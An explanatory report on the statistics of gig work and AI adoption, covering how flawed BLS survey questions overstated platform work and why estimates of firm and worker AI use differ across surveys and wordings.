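In May 2017, BLS asked a national sample of workers whether they had found short jobs through a website or an app. The answers implied that 5.1 million people had, but those who said yes included a surgeon, a local police officer and the vice president of a major bank. BLS reviewed the answers one by one and cut the estimate to 1.6 million.

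### Three overlapping kinds of work

BLS has no definition of "gig work", and researchers do not agree on one. BLS's *Electronically mediated work* (2018) uses three narrower concepts:

- Contingent work is a job that is temporary or that the worker does not expect to last.
- Alternative arrangements cover independent contractors, on-call workers such as substitute teachers, temporary agency workers, and people whose employer contracts out their services, as security firms do.
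- Electronically mediated work consists of short jobs or tasks that people find through a website or app that both connects them with customers and arranges payment. BLS now calls it digital platform employment.

Three imaginary workers show how the concepts differ.

| Worker | Contingent | Alternative arrangement | Electronically mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker on a salary who drives for Uber on Saturdays | No | No | Yes |
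| Hospital nurse who records medication in an app | No | No | No |
| Freelance editor, six years with one publisher | No | Yes | No |

The driver is an independent contractor on Saturdays, but BLS traditionally applied the first two concepts only to a person's main job, the one with the most hours. The nurse uses an app all day, but the hospital finds her patients and pays her. If she also took single shifts through an app that matched her with clinics and paid her, those shifts would count.

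The editor is an independent contractor, and her work is not contingent as long as she expects it to last. Her case would be harder to classify if she had found the publisher on a freelancing site that still handled the payments, because the site would do everything the definition requires, but the job would not be short.

A worker must meet both parts of the definition to count. A handyman who finds customers through Craigslist, a classified advertising site, does not count, because the customers pay him directly. A barista does not count just because customers order coffee through an app.

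### The main job in the past week

BLS measures these kinds of work with the Contingent Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The supplement ran in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2001 and 2005, and then not again until May 2017. BLS's *3.8 percent of workers were contingent in May 2017* reports that the contingent share of workers fell from 4.9 percent in 1995 to 4.1 percent in 2005 and 3.8 percent in 2017.

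Many people doubted that the share had fallen, because Uber and similar companies had started after 2005. *Contingent Workforce*, a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the result led researchers and policymakers to question the measure. BLS officials told GAO that the supplement could miss supplemental and occasional work because it covered contingent and alternative work only in main jobs and only in the past week.

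In late 2015 the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger ran their own version of the supplement and found that the share of workers in alternative arrangements had grown from just over 10 percent in 2005 to 15.8 percent. According to OnLabor, a blog on labor law, many people expected the official survey to confirm this growth. Instead, BLS found a share of 10.1 percent in 2017.

In a 2026 filing, the *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, BLS explains why it does not treat its survey as comparable to a private one. The private survey had a much smaller sample and left out some of the questions that identify alternative arrangements. Both surveys found that platform work was rare, and in the private survey only 0.5 percent of workers had found customers through an online intermediary.

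### Four questions at the end of a long form

BLS got the money for the 2017 supplement only in 2016. The Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, had to reprogram the whole questionnaire in new software, and BLS concluded that it could add no more than four simple questions, at the end. A team of economists and survey specialists decided to use them to ask about electronically mediated work.

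One question covered tasks done in person. It described companies that connect people directly with customers through a website or app and also handle the payment, gave examples such as driving people in your own car or doing household errands, and then asked whether this described any work the person did last week. Another question covered tasks done entirely online, such as data entry and graphic design. Anyone who answered yes to either was asked whether the work was for a main job, a second job or extra pay.

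BLS did not ask about Uber or TaskRabbit by name, though that would have been the simplest approach. It avoids company names because companies come and go, and because people who work for a company not on the list may answer no. It considered asking about the past month or year, but feared this would confuse people who had just answered dozens of questions about last week. It also asked only people the survey had already classed as employed.

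### What the tests had shown

BLS tested the draft in 2016 with 24 interviews in its Washington laboratory and 138 people online. In the laboratory, 14 people said yes to the in-person question and four of them were wrong, mostly because they had found customers on sites like Craigslist. Kopp and Edgar conclude in *Electronically Mediated Work Question Cognitive Testing* (2016) that the question performed well in the laboratory. In the online test, 18 of 57 yes answers were wrong.

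The laboratory result looks worse as a share of the people who should have said no. Fourteen of the 24 participants had not done this kind of work, and four of those 14, or 29 percent, said they had. BLS had recruited people with jobs close to platform work, such as taxi drivers, so the rate of false yeses among all workers was bound to be lower. But even a tenth of the laboratory rate, among the 99 percent of workers who do no platform work, would produce almost three false yeses for every true one.

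BLS originally planned to include some people with no connection to gig work. Its test plan, *Note to Reviewer* (Kopp 2016), called for five participants chosen without screening. But all 24 people BLS interviewed came from platform work or similar jobs, including pizza delivery.

The question about online work did badly in both tests. In the laboratory, all three people who said yes were wrong. The online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Of the 42 who said no, 31 should have said yes. Many assumed that BLS did not mean the site they were using.

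Kopp and Edgar proposed clearer wording and warned that nobody had tested it. BLS adopted the new wording without another round of tests because it was short of time and money.

### "Yes, I drive my car to work"

BLS staff listened to about 100 interviews that the Census Bureau had recorded at its telephone centers. To answer correctly, people had to check several conditions at once, but many said yes if one condition held or if an example sounded like their job. One person said yes because "I drive my car to work". A university lecturer who taught online said yes, as did a gravel delivery driver who looked up routes on an app.

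Some interviewers added to the errors. Interviewers had prepared for the whole supplement with an hour of self-study that covered the new questions last. When respondents hesitated, many interviewers just repeated the examples. A few talked respondents out of a correct "no" with remarks like "but you do use a computer, don't you?"

### Why a small error rate ruins a rare count

Suppose a survey asks 40,000 workers whether they do platform work, and 400 of them, or 1 percent, do. All 400 say yes. Of the other 39,600, 2.5 percent misunderstand the question and say yes, which adds 990 people. The survey then shows 1,390 platform workers, or 3.5 percent, but 71 percent of them do no platform work.

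A question that 97.5 percent of people outside a group answer correctly works well when the activity is common. If half of the 40,000 people did platform work, there would be 20,000 correct yeses and 500 false ones, so only 2.4 percent of the yeses would be wrong.

When an activity is rare, wrong "no" answers distort the estimate much less than wrong "yes" answers. If one in ten of the 400 platform workers said no, the survey would miss 40 people, compared with the 990 it wrongly counted.

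Wrong answers can also distort trends. If more people started using apps at work, and the share who wrongly say yes rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, the survey would show platform work growing by more than a quarter, even if the number of people doing it had not changed.

The numbers in this example are close to the actual ones. If BLS's corrected figures are right, the survey counted about 2.3 percent of the workers who did no platform work as doing it.

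### Recoding by hand

BLS considered whether the data were too flawed to publish. It decided to check the yes answers against each person's own description of their main job and the name of their employer, which the survey had also collected.

BLS staff worked in groups of five. Someone read out the details of a case, and each person independently judged whether the job could be electronically mediated work, answering yes, no or maybe. BLS changed a survey answer only if all five said no, or if four said no and one said maybe. It also searched the "no" answers for words such as "Uber" and "freelance", and found nine mistakes in about 175 records.

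| May 2017 | Yes answers collected | After recoding | Workers, as collected | After recoding | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 912 | 277 | 3.0 million | 1.0 million | 2.0% → 0.6% |
| Online | 963 | 208 | 3.0 million | 0.7 million | 1.9% → 0.5% |
| Either | about 1,580 | about 460 | 5.1 million | 1.6 million | 3.3% → 1.0% |

The answer counts in the last row allow for people who said yes to both questions, whose number fell from 293 to 23. The final estimate of 1.0 percent is therefore based on about 460 answers from a survey of more than 46,000 people, which is very few for estimates by industry or age.

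The corrected figure is probably still too high. BLS had job descriptions for only about a quarter of people with second jobs, and none for extra work for pay, so it had to accept most of those answers. Those answers make up about a quarter of the corrected total. Weekend gig drivers do this kind of work, so the estimate is least reliable for the people the older questions missed.

BLS published both sets of figures and advised against using the four questions again. Its main lessons were to test questions on people outside the group of interest, to retest after rewording, and to train interviewers better. I think the first matters most, because it would have exposed the problem before the survey began.

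### The same mistake elsewhere

British researchers who simply asked people whether they had earned money on a digital platform got surprisingly high numbers. O'Farrell (2019) recounts in *Digital platforms* that follow-up questions revealed many people had counted winnings from gambling websites.

A German telephone survey initially put the share of adults who had ever done platform work at 2.9 percent. Many of these respondents could not name their platform, or named something else, such as a job search site. The researchers cut the estimate to 0.85 percent, according to the OECD's *A critical review of existing statistical sources on digital platform employment*. The correction removed 71 percent of the original estimate, close to the 68 percent that BLS removed from its own.

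The OECD's review also shows how much results depend on the way people are interviewed. A 2018 online survey in 16 EU countries found that 11 percent of adults had at some point worked through a platform. Face-to-face surveys of randomly chosen people in five central and eastern European countries found that between 0.4 and 3 percent did so every month. The periods and countries differ, but people who answer online surveys for pay are also more likely than others to do paid tasks online. One research team surveyed Switzerland both by telephone and online, and found fewer platform workers by telephone.

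The OECD expects interviewers to improve answers because they can explain difficult concepts and question inconsistent replies. BLS's recordings suggest that this works only if the interviewers understand the concepts themselves.

Naming companies may help more. Statistics Finland found that it had to name them to get accurate answers, and Norwegian researchers reported that mentioning specific platforms improved the answers they got. BLS reasonably worried that the list would go out of date, but an agency can update a list, while BLS could not fix the 2017 questions by adding examples. However, each new list might change the answers, so they would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

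### Tax and bank records

Tax records avoid the problem of misunderstood questions. US companies use tax forms in the 1099 series to report many payments to people who are not their employees. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) counted about 5.6 million people who received these forms from platform companies in 2023, three times as many as in 2019.

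The 5.6 million people in the tax data equal roughly 3.5 percent of employment. This does not contradict BLS's 1.0 percent, because the tax data cover a later year, after the pandemic, and a whole year rather than a single week. If those people had worked through platforms for an average of 13 weeks that year, a one-week survey would have found about 1.4 million of them, or a little under 1 percent of employment.

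Tax records also have gaps. They miss people whose platform filed no form, and they do not show how many hours anyone worked, so only the amount earned distinguishes a full-time driver from someone who drove for a month.

Researchers can use bank records to follow platform income month by month, but only for people whose accounts they can see. Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there* reports that roughly 1 percent of workers use platforms to arrange work in a month, whether measured by surveys, tax returns or bank accounts. The tax figure it uses, 0.7 percent, comes from an earlier Treasury analysis, so the agreement among the three sources is weak evidence about the years since the pandemic.

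Surveys differ for similar reasons. The private survey behind *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* asked about both the past week and the past six months, while the Pew Research Center asked about a full year and used a broader definition.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and Krueger, 2015 | Past week | 0.5% of workers |
| BLS, 2017, recoded | Past week | 1.0% of workers |
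| *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* | Past week, main job only | 1.6% of adults |
| *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* | Past six months | 4.4% of adults |
| Garin and colleagues, tax forms | 2023 | 5.6 million people |
| Pew Research Center, 2016 | Past year | 8% of adults |

### An international handbook without a single definition

The OECD replaced its two definitions of online sales with one, but it lets countries adapt its definition of platform work. Its *Handbook on Measuring Digital Platform Employment and Work* notes that no internationally agreed definition exists and that household surveys have not managed to identify platform workers properly. It offers a general concept, work that people do through or on a digital platform, and a framework in which countries can, for example, include or leave out people who produce goods.

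In *The What and How of Measuring Digital Platform Work*, BLS economist Polivka explains why one definition may not suit everyone. Polivka ranks activities by how much of the labor the platform arranges. Someone who finds childcare work through an app is clearly a platform worker. A driver also supplies a car, but the app still arranges the driving. A potter who sells mugs on Etsy may work long hours, but the site arranges only the sale. A landlord on Airbnb may do hardly any work.

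Which work to count as gig work depends on the purpose of the count. Officials enforcing minimum wage laws may care mainly about in-person work. Polivka suggests that researchers studying whether AI threatens platform work may want to count only online tasks, which are easier to automate than driving or childcare.

### The redesigned questions

BLS says it contracted with the National Academies for a panel to review the supplement and followed the panel's advice in expanding the questions for July 2023. The expanded supplement had up to 17 questions about task-based and platform work on the main job and 15 about the second job. They covered features of the work separately rather than putting every condition into one question.

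BLS (2024) published the 2023 survey's results for the older concepts. Contingent workers made up 4.3 percent of the employed, and independent contractors 7.4 percent, up from 6.9 percent in 2017. BLS held back the platform estimates and said it would publish them later, but its 2026 filing mentions only the 2024 news release from the 2023 survey. The recoded 1.0 percent for May 2017 therefore still appears to be the only official US estimate of platform work, although BLS ran the supplement again in May 2025.

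BLS then planned another redesign for July 2026. Its *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) replaces the two sets of platform questions with a single set of 24, about half of them new. The questions cover the last four weeks as well as the last week, and BLS will also ask them of people who are not employed. The weekend driver would now count even if she had taken last weekend off, and so would a retired person who delivered groceries three weeks ago.

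This time BLS tested the questions on a wider range of people. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine 2026) describes 17 interviews followed by an online test with 472 people, about 200 of whom did other freelance or salaried work. Of 243 people who had worked through an app in the last four weeks, 30 had not done so in the last week. This suggests that asking about four weeks finds more workers than asking about one, but the participants were mostly gig and freelance workers, so the test cannot show how many more it will find in the whole population.

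People in the interviews still focused on the examples. "When you start listing, that's all you see," one participant said. BLS added a note that other kinds of work count too. The questionnaire also asked for the name of the app or website, and most people in the online test named ones that fit. If BLS collects the names in the survey itself, it can check second jobs and extra work, which it mostly could not do in 2017.

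Even with better wording, the Current Population Survey will reach few platform workers because platform work is rare. It samples about 60,000 households, the same number as in 1981, so an activity that involves 1 percent of workers will show up in only a few hundred interviews. BLS says the survey has become less reliable as the population has grown and fewer people have responded.

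## What counts as using AI: surveys of firms and workers

BLS's questions about gig work failed because many people who did no such work answered yes. Several surveys of AI use seem to have worked better, but their results differ widely. Near the end of 2025, 18 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and 41 percent of workers said in a household survey that they used it at work. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the rate was 78 percent.

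All three numbers are adoption rates, meaning the share of some group that reports using a technology. The group can be defined in at least three ways:

- The firm rate is the share of firms that report using AI, with each firm counted once.
- The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI.
- The worker rate is the share of workers who report using AI themselves.

### A question every two weeks

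The Census Bureau's rate comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which covers nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts. Six panels of firms take turns responding, so consecutive results come from different firms. About 10 percent of firms, or roughly 117,000, responded during the second AI supplement, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Since September 2023 the form has included a question about AI use in the last two weeks. It first asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The U.S. Census Bureau chose that wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau had also asked about AI in its 2019 Annual Business Survey, from which researchers estimated that 3 percent of firms and 13 percent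 of workers used it.

Under the first BTOS wording, the AI use rate rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The early rates were low enough for mistaken yes answers, which ruined the gig work count, to matter here too. If one in a hundred firms that did not use AI had said yes by mistake, about a quarter of the yes answers in September 2023 would have been wrong. At the rates of late 2026, the same error would make only about 3 percent of the yes answers wrong.

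BTOS also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, and their forecasts have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent expected to be using it by midyear, and roughly that many were. In spring 2026, firms' answers implied that about 22 percent would be using it by autumn, and the actual rate was slightly higher.

The Bureau widened the question to cover "any of its business functions" in November 2025, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Under the wider wording, the rate rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

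### Three surveys from the same weeks

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares BTOS with two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey has asked individuals every quarter since August 2024 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly online panel of senior executives, asked about AI in November 2025.

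The table adds the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate to Allen's figures.

| Source, late 2025 | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, firm rate | One person per firm | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | One person per firm | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Their own use of generative AI at work | 41% |
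| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Any AI technology on a list | 78% |

The list given to executives included large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), machine learning for processing data or images, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Executives could tick as many as applied.

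Allen describes the 78 percent as an employment-weighted estimate, which makes it the share of workers at firms that use AI. People often quote it as a share of firms, as Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who designed the questions, do in *Firm Data on AI*. Comparing it with the 18 percent as if both were shares of firms makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

### One economy, several correct rates

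Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. Nine of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI.

The firm rate is 14 percent, because 14 of the 100 firms use AI. The employment-weighted rate is the share of all workers who work at those firms. The nine small ones employ 45 people and the five large ones employ 2,500, which makes 2,545 of the economy's 5,450 workers, or about 47 percent.

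If half the staff at each of those 14 firms use AI themselves, the worker rate is about 23 percent. If a survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, as many surveys do, its firm rate is 50 percent, because five of the ten large firms use AI. All four numbers are correct, and they don't differ because anyone misunderstood a question.

The US economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, according to Allen. They are also the heaviest users of AI. Firms with fewer than 50 employees supplied about 90 percent of responses to the BTOS and 38 percent of responses to the Atlanta Fed's AI questions.

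A minimum firm size matters less in the US than in the example, because very small American firms use AI about as often as somewhat larger ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts averages of the six BTOS rounds to early October 2026. The share of firms using AI was 23.3 percent among those with one to four employees, 22.1 percent among those with 10 to 19, and 40.7 percent among those with 250 or more.

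### From 78 percent to 18

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ probably mainly because they sample different mixes of firms and count different units. The Census Bureau's figures allow a rough check, because its second AI supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. They did in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when firms are weighted by employment. That question matches the executives' answers about language models more closely than the question about business functions does.

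| Measure | Rate | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, any listed AI technology, employment-weighted | 78% | |
| Executives, large language models only, employment-weighted | 54% | −24 |
| Census, workers use AI in tasks, employment-weighted | 41% | −13 |
| Census, AI in a business function, employment-weighted | 32% | −9 |
| Census, AI in a business function, each firm counted once | 18% | −14 |

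Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The largest step, 24 points, comes from firms that don't use language models but do use something else on the executives' list, such as machine learning for data processing. The sizes of the steps would change if they were taken in another order, and the two questions in the middle of the table are only roughly alike. Even so, the definition of AI seems to matter at least as much as the weighting.

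The 13-point step is the only one that compares two surveys, so it also reflects every other difference between them, including who answers. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone and verifies who they are, and 70 percent of its respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that such people are well placed to know what their firms do. A BTOS form may reach someone who is not well placed to know this.

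In late 2025, about 10 or 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Leaving those firms out would raise the share of firms using AI only from 18 percent to about 20 percent. Respondents who wrongly believe that their firm does not use AI would distort this figure more, but nobody can count them.

Surveys may also overstate AI use. Allen notes that senior leaders may now face pressure to report AI use as an effort to improve efficiency. Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may run better-organized firms than average, and Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI.

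### When workers report more use than their employers

Forty-one percent of workers reported using generative AI at work. By the Census Bureau's employment-weighted estimate, firms where workers use AI in their tasks also accounted for 41 percent of employment. Anyone who uses AI at work is employed at such a firm, so both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it, which is hard to believe.

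The reference period explains a little of this. The 41 percent covers any use at work, while 35 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week. Even the weekly figure would require about 86 percent of the staff at those firms to be users. The populations also differ, because a household survey includes government employees and the self-employed, and BTOS does not.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the people who fill in the Census form do not know about much of the AI use at their firms. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found many employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this still matters much, because so many executives report AI use at their firms. But the person who fills in the form may not know what the executives know.

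The worker rate fits the Atlanta Fed's figures more easily. If 78 percent of workers are at firms that use some kind of AI and 41 percent use generative AI themselves, about half the staff at those firms use generative AI. Allen treats the executives' rate as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools.

Payment records can show AI use without a survey. More than half of businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That was twice the BTOS rate for about the same weeks, but Ramp's customers may not resemble other firms. Payment records also miss firms that use only free tools, so a representative sample of them could well show a lower rate than a survey.

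### One question or a list of eight

Europe's main survey of firms, which Eurostat coordinates in 32 countries, lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Researchers had puzzled over why American workers used AI more than European workers did while American firms seemed to use it less than European firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this mismatch to the wording of the questions.

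The European survey also asks firms what they use AI for. About 21 percent of AI-using firms in the EU used it in production processes, compared with 35 percent for marketing and sales and 31 percent for organizing the business. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it in production.

In early 2025, 7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services, while about 4 percent of EU firms used it in production processes. If the relationship between production use and overall use were the same in the US as in Europe, about 34 percent of American firms would have been using AI for some purpose, close to the rate in the Netherlands. But when the Bureau widened its question, the rate rose from about 10 percent to only 17, rather than the roughly 45 percent that the same method would have predicted.

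The St. Louis Fed's main explanation for the shortfall is that one general question with a few examples misses AI use that a list would capture. A manager who does not think of the company's translation software as AI may recognize it on a list. The Census Bureau's supplements, which ask about more technologies and functions, show higher rates of AI use than its core question.

Another possibility would make the 34 percent too high. The European form has separate boxes for marketing, accounting and production, while the first BTOS question gave firms only one chance to say yes. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot is producing a service, and a shop that writes its advertisements with one might have said yes because it had nowhere else to report that use. If so, the old 10 percent already included many uses that a European firm would have recorded under another heading, and multiplying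 it by five counts them again.

British data suggest that listing technologies in a question does not by itself produce a high rate of reported AI use. ONS gives firms nearly the same list as the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a survey of executives that used the same questions as the Atlanta Fed's. The panel found 71 percent of firms using AI in the three months to January 2026, while ONS found 35 percent of firms with 10 or more employees using it that June, when the rate should have been higher. Weighting by size is unlikely to close the gap, because ONS found only 49 percent even among firms with 250 or more employees. Much of the gap probably comes from who answers and which firms agree to take part.

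### Official figures for 2026

Several European statistical offices published new rates of AI use in the autumn of 2026. Finland, Germany and Latvia take part in the survey that Eurostat coordinates, which leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees.

| Official survey | When in 2026 | Firms using AI | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Spring | 55% | 38% |
| Germany | 2026 | 37% | 26% |
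| UK, ONS, 10 or more employees | June | 35% | |
| UK government | January to April | 32% | 16% |
| US, BTOS, all employers | September to October | 24.6% | Not comparable |
| Latvia | 2026 | 18.5% | 12.2% |

The figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) for Latvia. The St. Louis Fed's ratio implies a rate of about 20 percent for the EU as a whole in 2025.

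The gap between Finland and Latvia is probably real, because the two offices ask the same kind of firm much the same questions. The gap also appears within individual technologies. In Finland 44 percent of firms used AI to analyze written text, compared with 13.8 percent in Latvia. Among Latvia's large firms, 62.9 percent use AI, compared with 83 percent of Finnish firms with at least 100 employees. Only 15.3 percent of Latvia's small firms use it. The comparison between Latvia and the US is much weaker, since the American survey does not list specific technologies in its question and includes the smallest firms.

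The British government's survey relies on 3,503 telephone interviews, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the survey's AI adoption rate doubled in a year. The rate is close to the ONS rate even though the two surveys differ in method and timing, which is some reassurance about both.

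Workers report more use than firms in these countries as well. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026) reports that 33.2 percent of employed people in Latvia's household survey used AI for work. That is almost twice the rate for firms. In Britain, ONS found that 55 percent of working people used AI for work or education. The St. Louis Fed's research on generative AI use on the job found a rate of about 36 percent among British workers. Part of that difference is probably because ONS included education.

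### When most firms say yes

A firm where one person uses a chatbot to polish emails counts as using AI, just as a firm that has handed its customer service to AI does. In Finland, 96 percent of firms in publishing and information services use AI, so that rate can rise by at most four percentage points, however much more those firms do with it.

The yes-or-no question is still useful where answers vary. About a third of Finnish construction firms use AI, for example, and in the US the rate has moved by seven points in less than a year. But the question can no longer distinguish among the heaviest users, the firms most likely to show effects on jobs or productivity. Statistical agencies have therefore begun to measure intensity, meaning how much each user uses the technology.

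The 2026 Census supplement asked firms in which of 15 business functions they used AI and which tasks their workers did with it.

| 2026 Census supplement | Most common answers | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Business functions, among firms using AI in any | Sales and marketing 52%, strategy and business development 45%, IT 41% | 57% use it in three or fewer |
| Worker tasks, among firms whose workers use generative AI | Writing or editing 85%, searching for information 50%, document analysis 47% | 65% use it for three or fewer |

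The two layers only partly overlap. In some firms, workers use AI for tasks but the firm reports no business function that uses it. Other firms use AI in a business function but not in workers' tasks. A bank, for example, might use AI software to screen payments for fraud while no employee uses a chatbot. A survey that asked about only one layer would miss some firms that use AI.

The supplement also asked what firms had changed to use AI. Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of users had changed nothing, about 15 percent had trained existing staff, and another 15 percent had built new workflows. Just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. In the British government's survey, only 14 percent of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

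ONS has tracked intensity for longer, by counting the AI technologies that each firm using AI reports. The average number per firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 between late 2023 and June 2026, which ONS interprets as a sign that AI has transformed few of these firms.

The average is a weak guide to change within firms, because the group of users nearly tripled over the same period, from 12 percent of firms to 35. Suppose the original 12 firms in every hundred went from an average of 1.4 technologies to 2.2, while 23 newcomers started with an average of 1.3. The average across all 35 would be 1.6, even though the early users' average had risen by more than half. Following the same firms over time would show whether this happened. The count also doesn't show how widely a firm uses each technology, since a language model counts as one whether the firm uses it for one job or fifty.

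In 2026, ONS added direct questions about how much firms used AI. Among firms that used AI and had 10 or more employees, 10 percent said they used it extensively, and 15 percent said more than half of their employees used it in their daily work. Large firms were much more likely to say they did not know. The person who completes the form at a large firm can probably say whether the firm has bought an AI system, but not how many employees use it each day.

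Workers and executives can report how much they use AI themselves. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI at work every day in the past week, and they made up less than a third of those who used it at all. Executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Frequency and hours of use may become poor measures as software agents work for hours after a single instruction.

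Allen suggests looking at tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. AI companies already record them, as electricity suppliers record kilowatt-hours, so nobody would have to remember how much AI they used. But a firm that does no more work with AI than before can still use more tokens if it switches to a model that reasons at greater length.

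## Breaks in a series: changing the question about AI

In the autumn of 2025, the share of US firms that reported using AI rose from 10 percent to 17.3 percent in eight weeks. Most of the rise came from the Census Bureau's rewording of the AI question in BTOS on November 17. Eleven months later the bureau reworded the question again, because the president had ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence".

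A series break is a point where a change of method or wording makes earlier and later values not comparable. Three things can move a figure across such a point:

reported change = real change + effect of the new method + sampling error

Someone who has only the two figures cannot separate these parts.

A series can also break when a survey changes which businesses it covers. Until September 2023, according to the Census Bureau, BTOS covered only businesses with a single location, so adding larger, multi-location companies could have shifted its results on any subject. The AI question avoided this problem because it began that same month. Changes in method don't always cause a visible break. BTOS replaces its whole sample every year, and in July 2026 the AI rate was 21.5 percent in the last round of the old sample and 21.8 percent in the first round of the new one.

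### From "producing goods or services" to "any business function"

When the Census Bureau asked for permission to test a new AI supplement, it described its core questions as unchanged. According to the Bureau's explanation, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, interviews with firms then turned up two problems.

Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then described using AI to hire staff, manage projects or keep accounts, or using software that came with AI features.

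The two groups answered no for different reasons. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI but answers no because it doesn't think of itself as producing anything has misread the question. A bakery that uses AI only to screen job applicants and answers no has read it correctly, since the Bureau deliberately chose narrow wording. Clearer wording would have been enough to count the law firm, but the Bureau had to widen the concept to count the bakery.

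The Bureau's new question asked about a business's use of AI "in any of its business functions". It kept the same two-week reference period and examples. The Bureau announced the change on December 3, according to Willison, sixteen days after it started using the new question.

Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compares the 10 percent of firms that reported using AI in September with the 17.3 percent in November. The government shutdown put eight weeks between the two surveys, so some of the increase is real growth. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits a trend to the series from the old question that rises by 4.4 percentage points a year in its last stretch. Eight weeks at that pace adds about 0.7 points, so the new wording and sampling error would account for about 6.6 of the 7.3 points. Even if firms had been adopting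 AI twice as fast that autumn, the remainder would be about 6 points.

The new wording raised reported AI use by a larger proportion in some industries than in others. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, or 10.6 points, and by 159 percent in manufacturing, or 7.5 points. These figures imply that the rate went from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from a little under 5 to about 12 percent in manufacturing. Professional firms appeared almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

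Under the old wording, the smallest firms reported higher rates than somewhat larger ones, but that difference has almost disappeared.

### Was it worth losing the old series?

Ramp reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change, arguing that the Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track the growth in AI use since 2023. The report is secondhand and does not name the economist, but the argument is serious.

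A flawed question can still measure growth if the flaw stays constant. Suppose half of all firms using AI always answer no. If true use doubles from 10 to 20 percent, measured use also doubles, from 5 to 10 percent.

The old series ran long enough without a change in the question to show when adoption sped up. Poleg's trend steepens from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, although Poleg calls the date exploratory because the method found it by searching the data. Goldschlag notes that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months also began to climb in August 2024, and that actual use began to rise faster at the start of 2025.

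The break also made it impossible to see whether a decline in AI use among large firms continued. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures in which use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. The old question ran for only a few more weeks. Use among large firms has risen strongly in the new series, but that series includes uses the old one left out.

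Ramp supports the change, arguing that "goods and services" is economists' language and that the old question missed finance, sales and customer service, where it expects AI to affect productivity first. Ramp has a stake in this, since it publishes a rival index and had argued for almost a year that the official rate was too low. Its own index stood at 46.6 percent in December 2025. Ramp goes too far in saying that the change makes the old data essentially worthless, because the old series still shows that AI use in production nearly tripled in two years.

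The Bureau was probably right to change the question, because service firms make up most of the economy and some of them thought the old one was not meant for them. The economist's objection is a reason to keep the old question for a while, which the Bureau could have done while also asking the new one.

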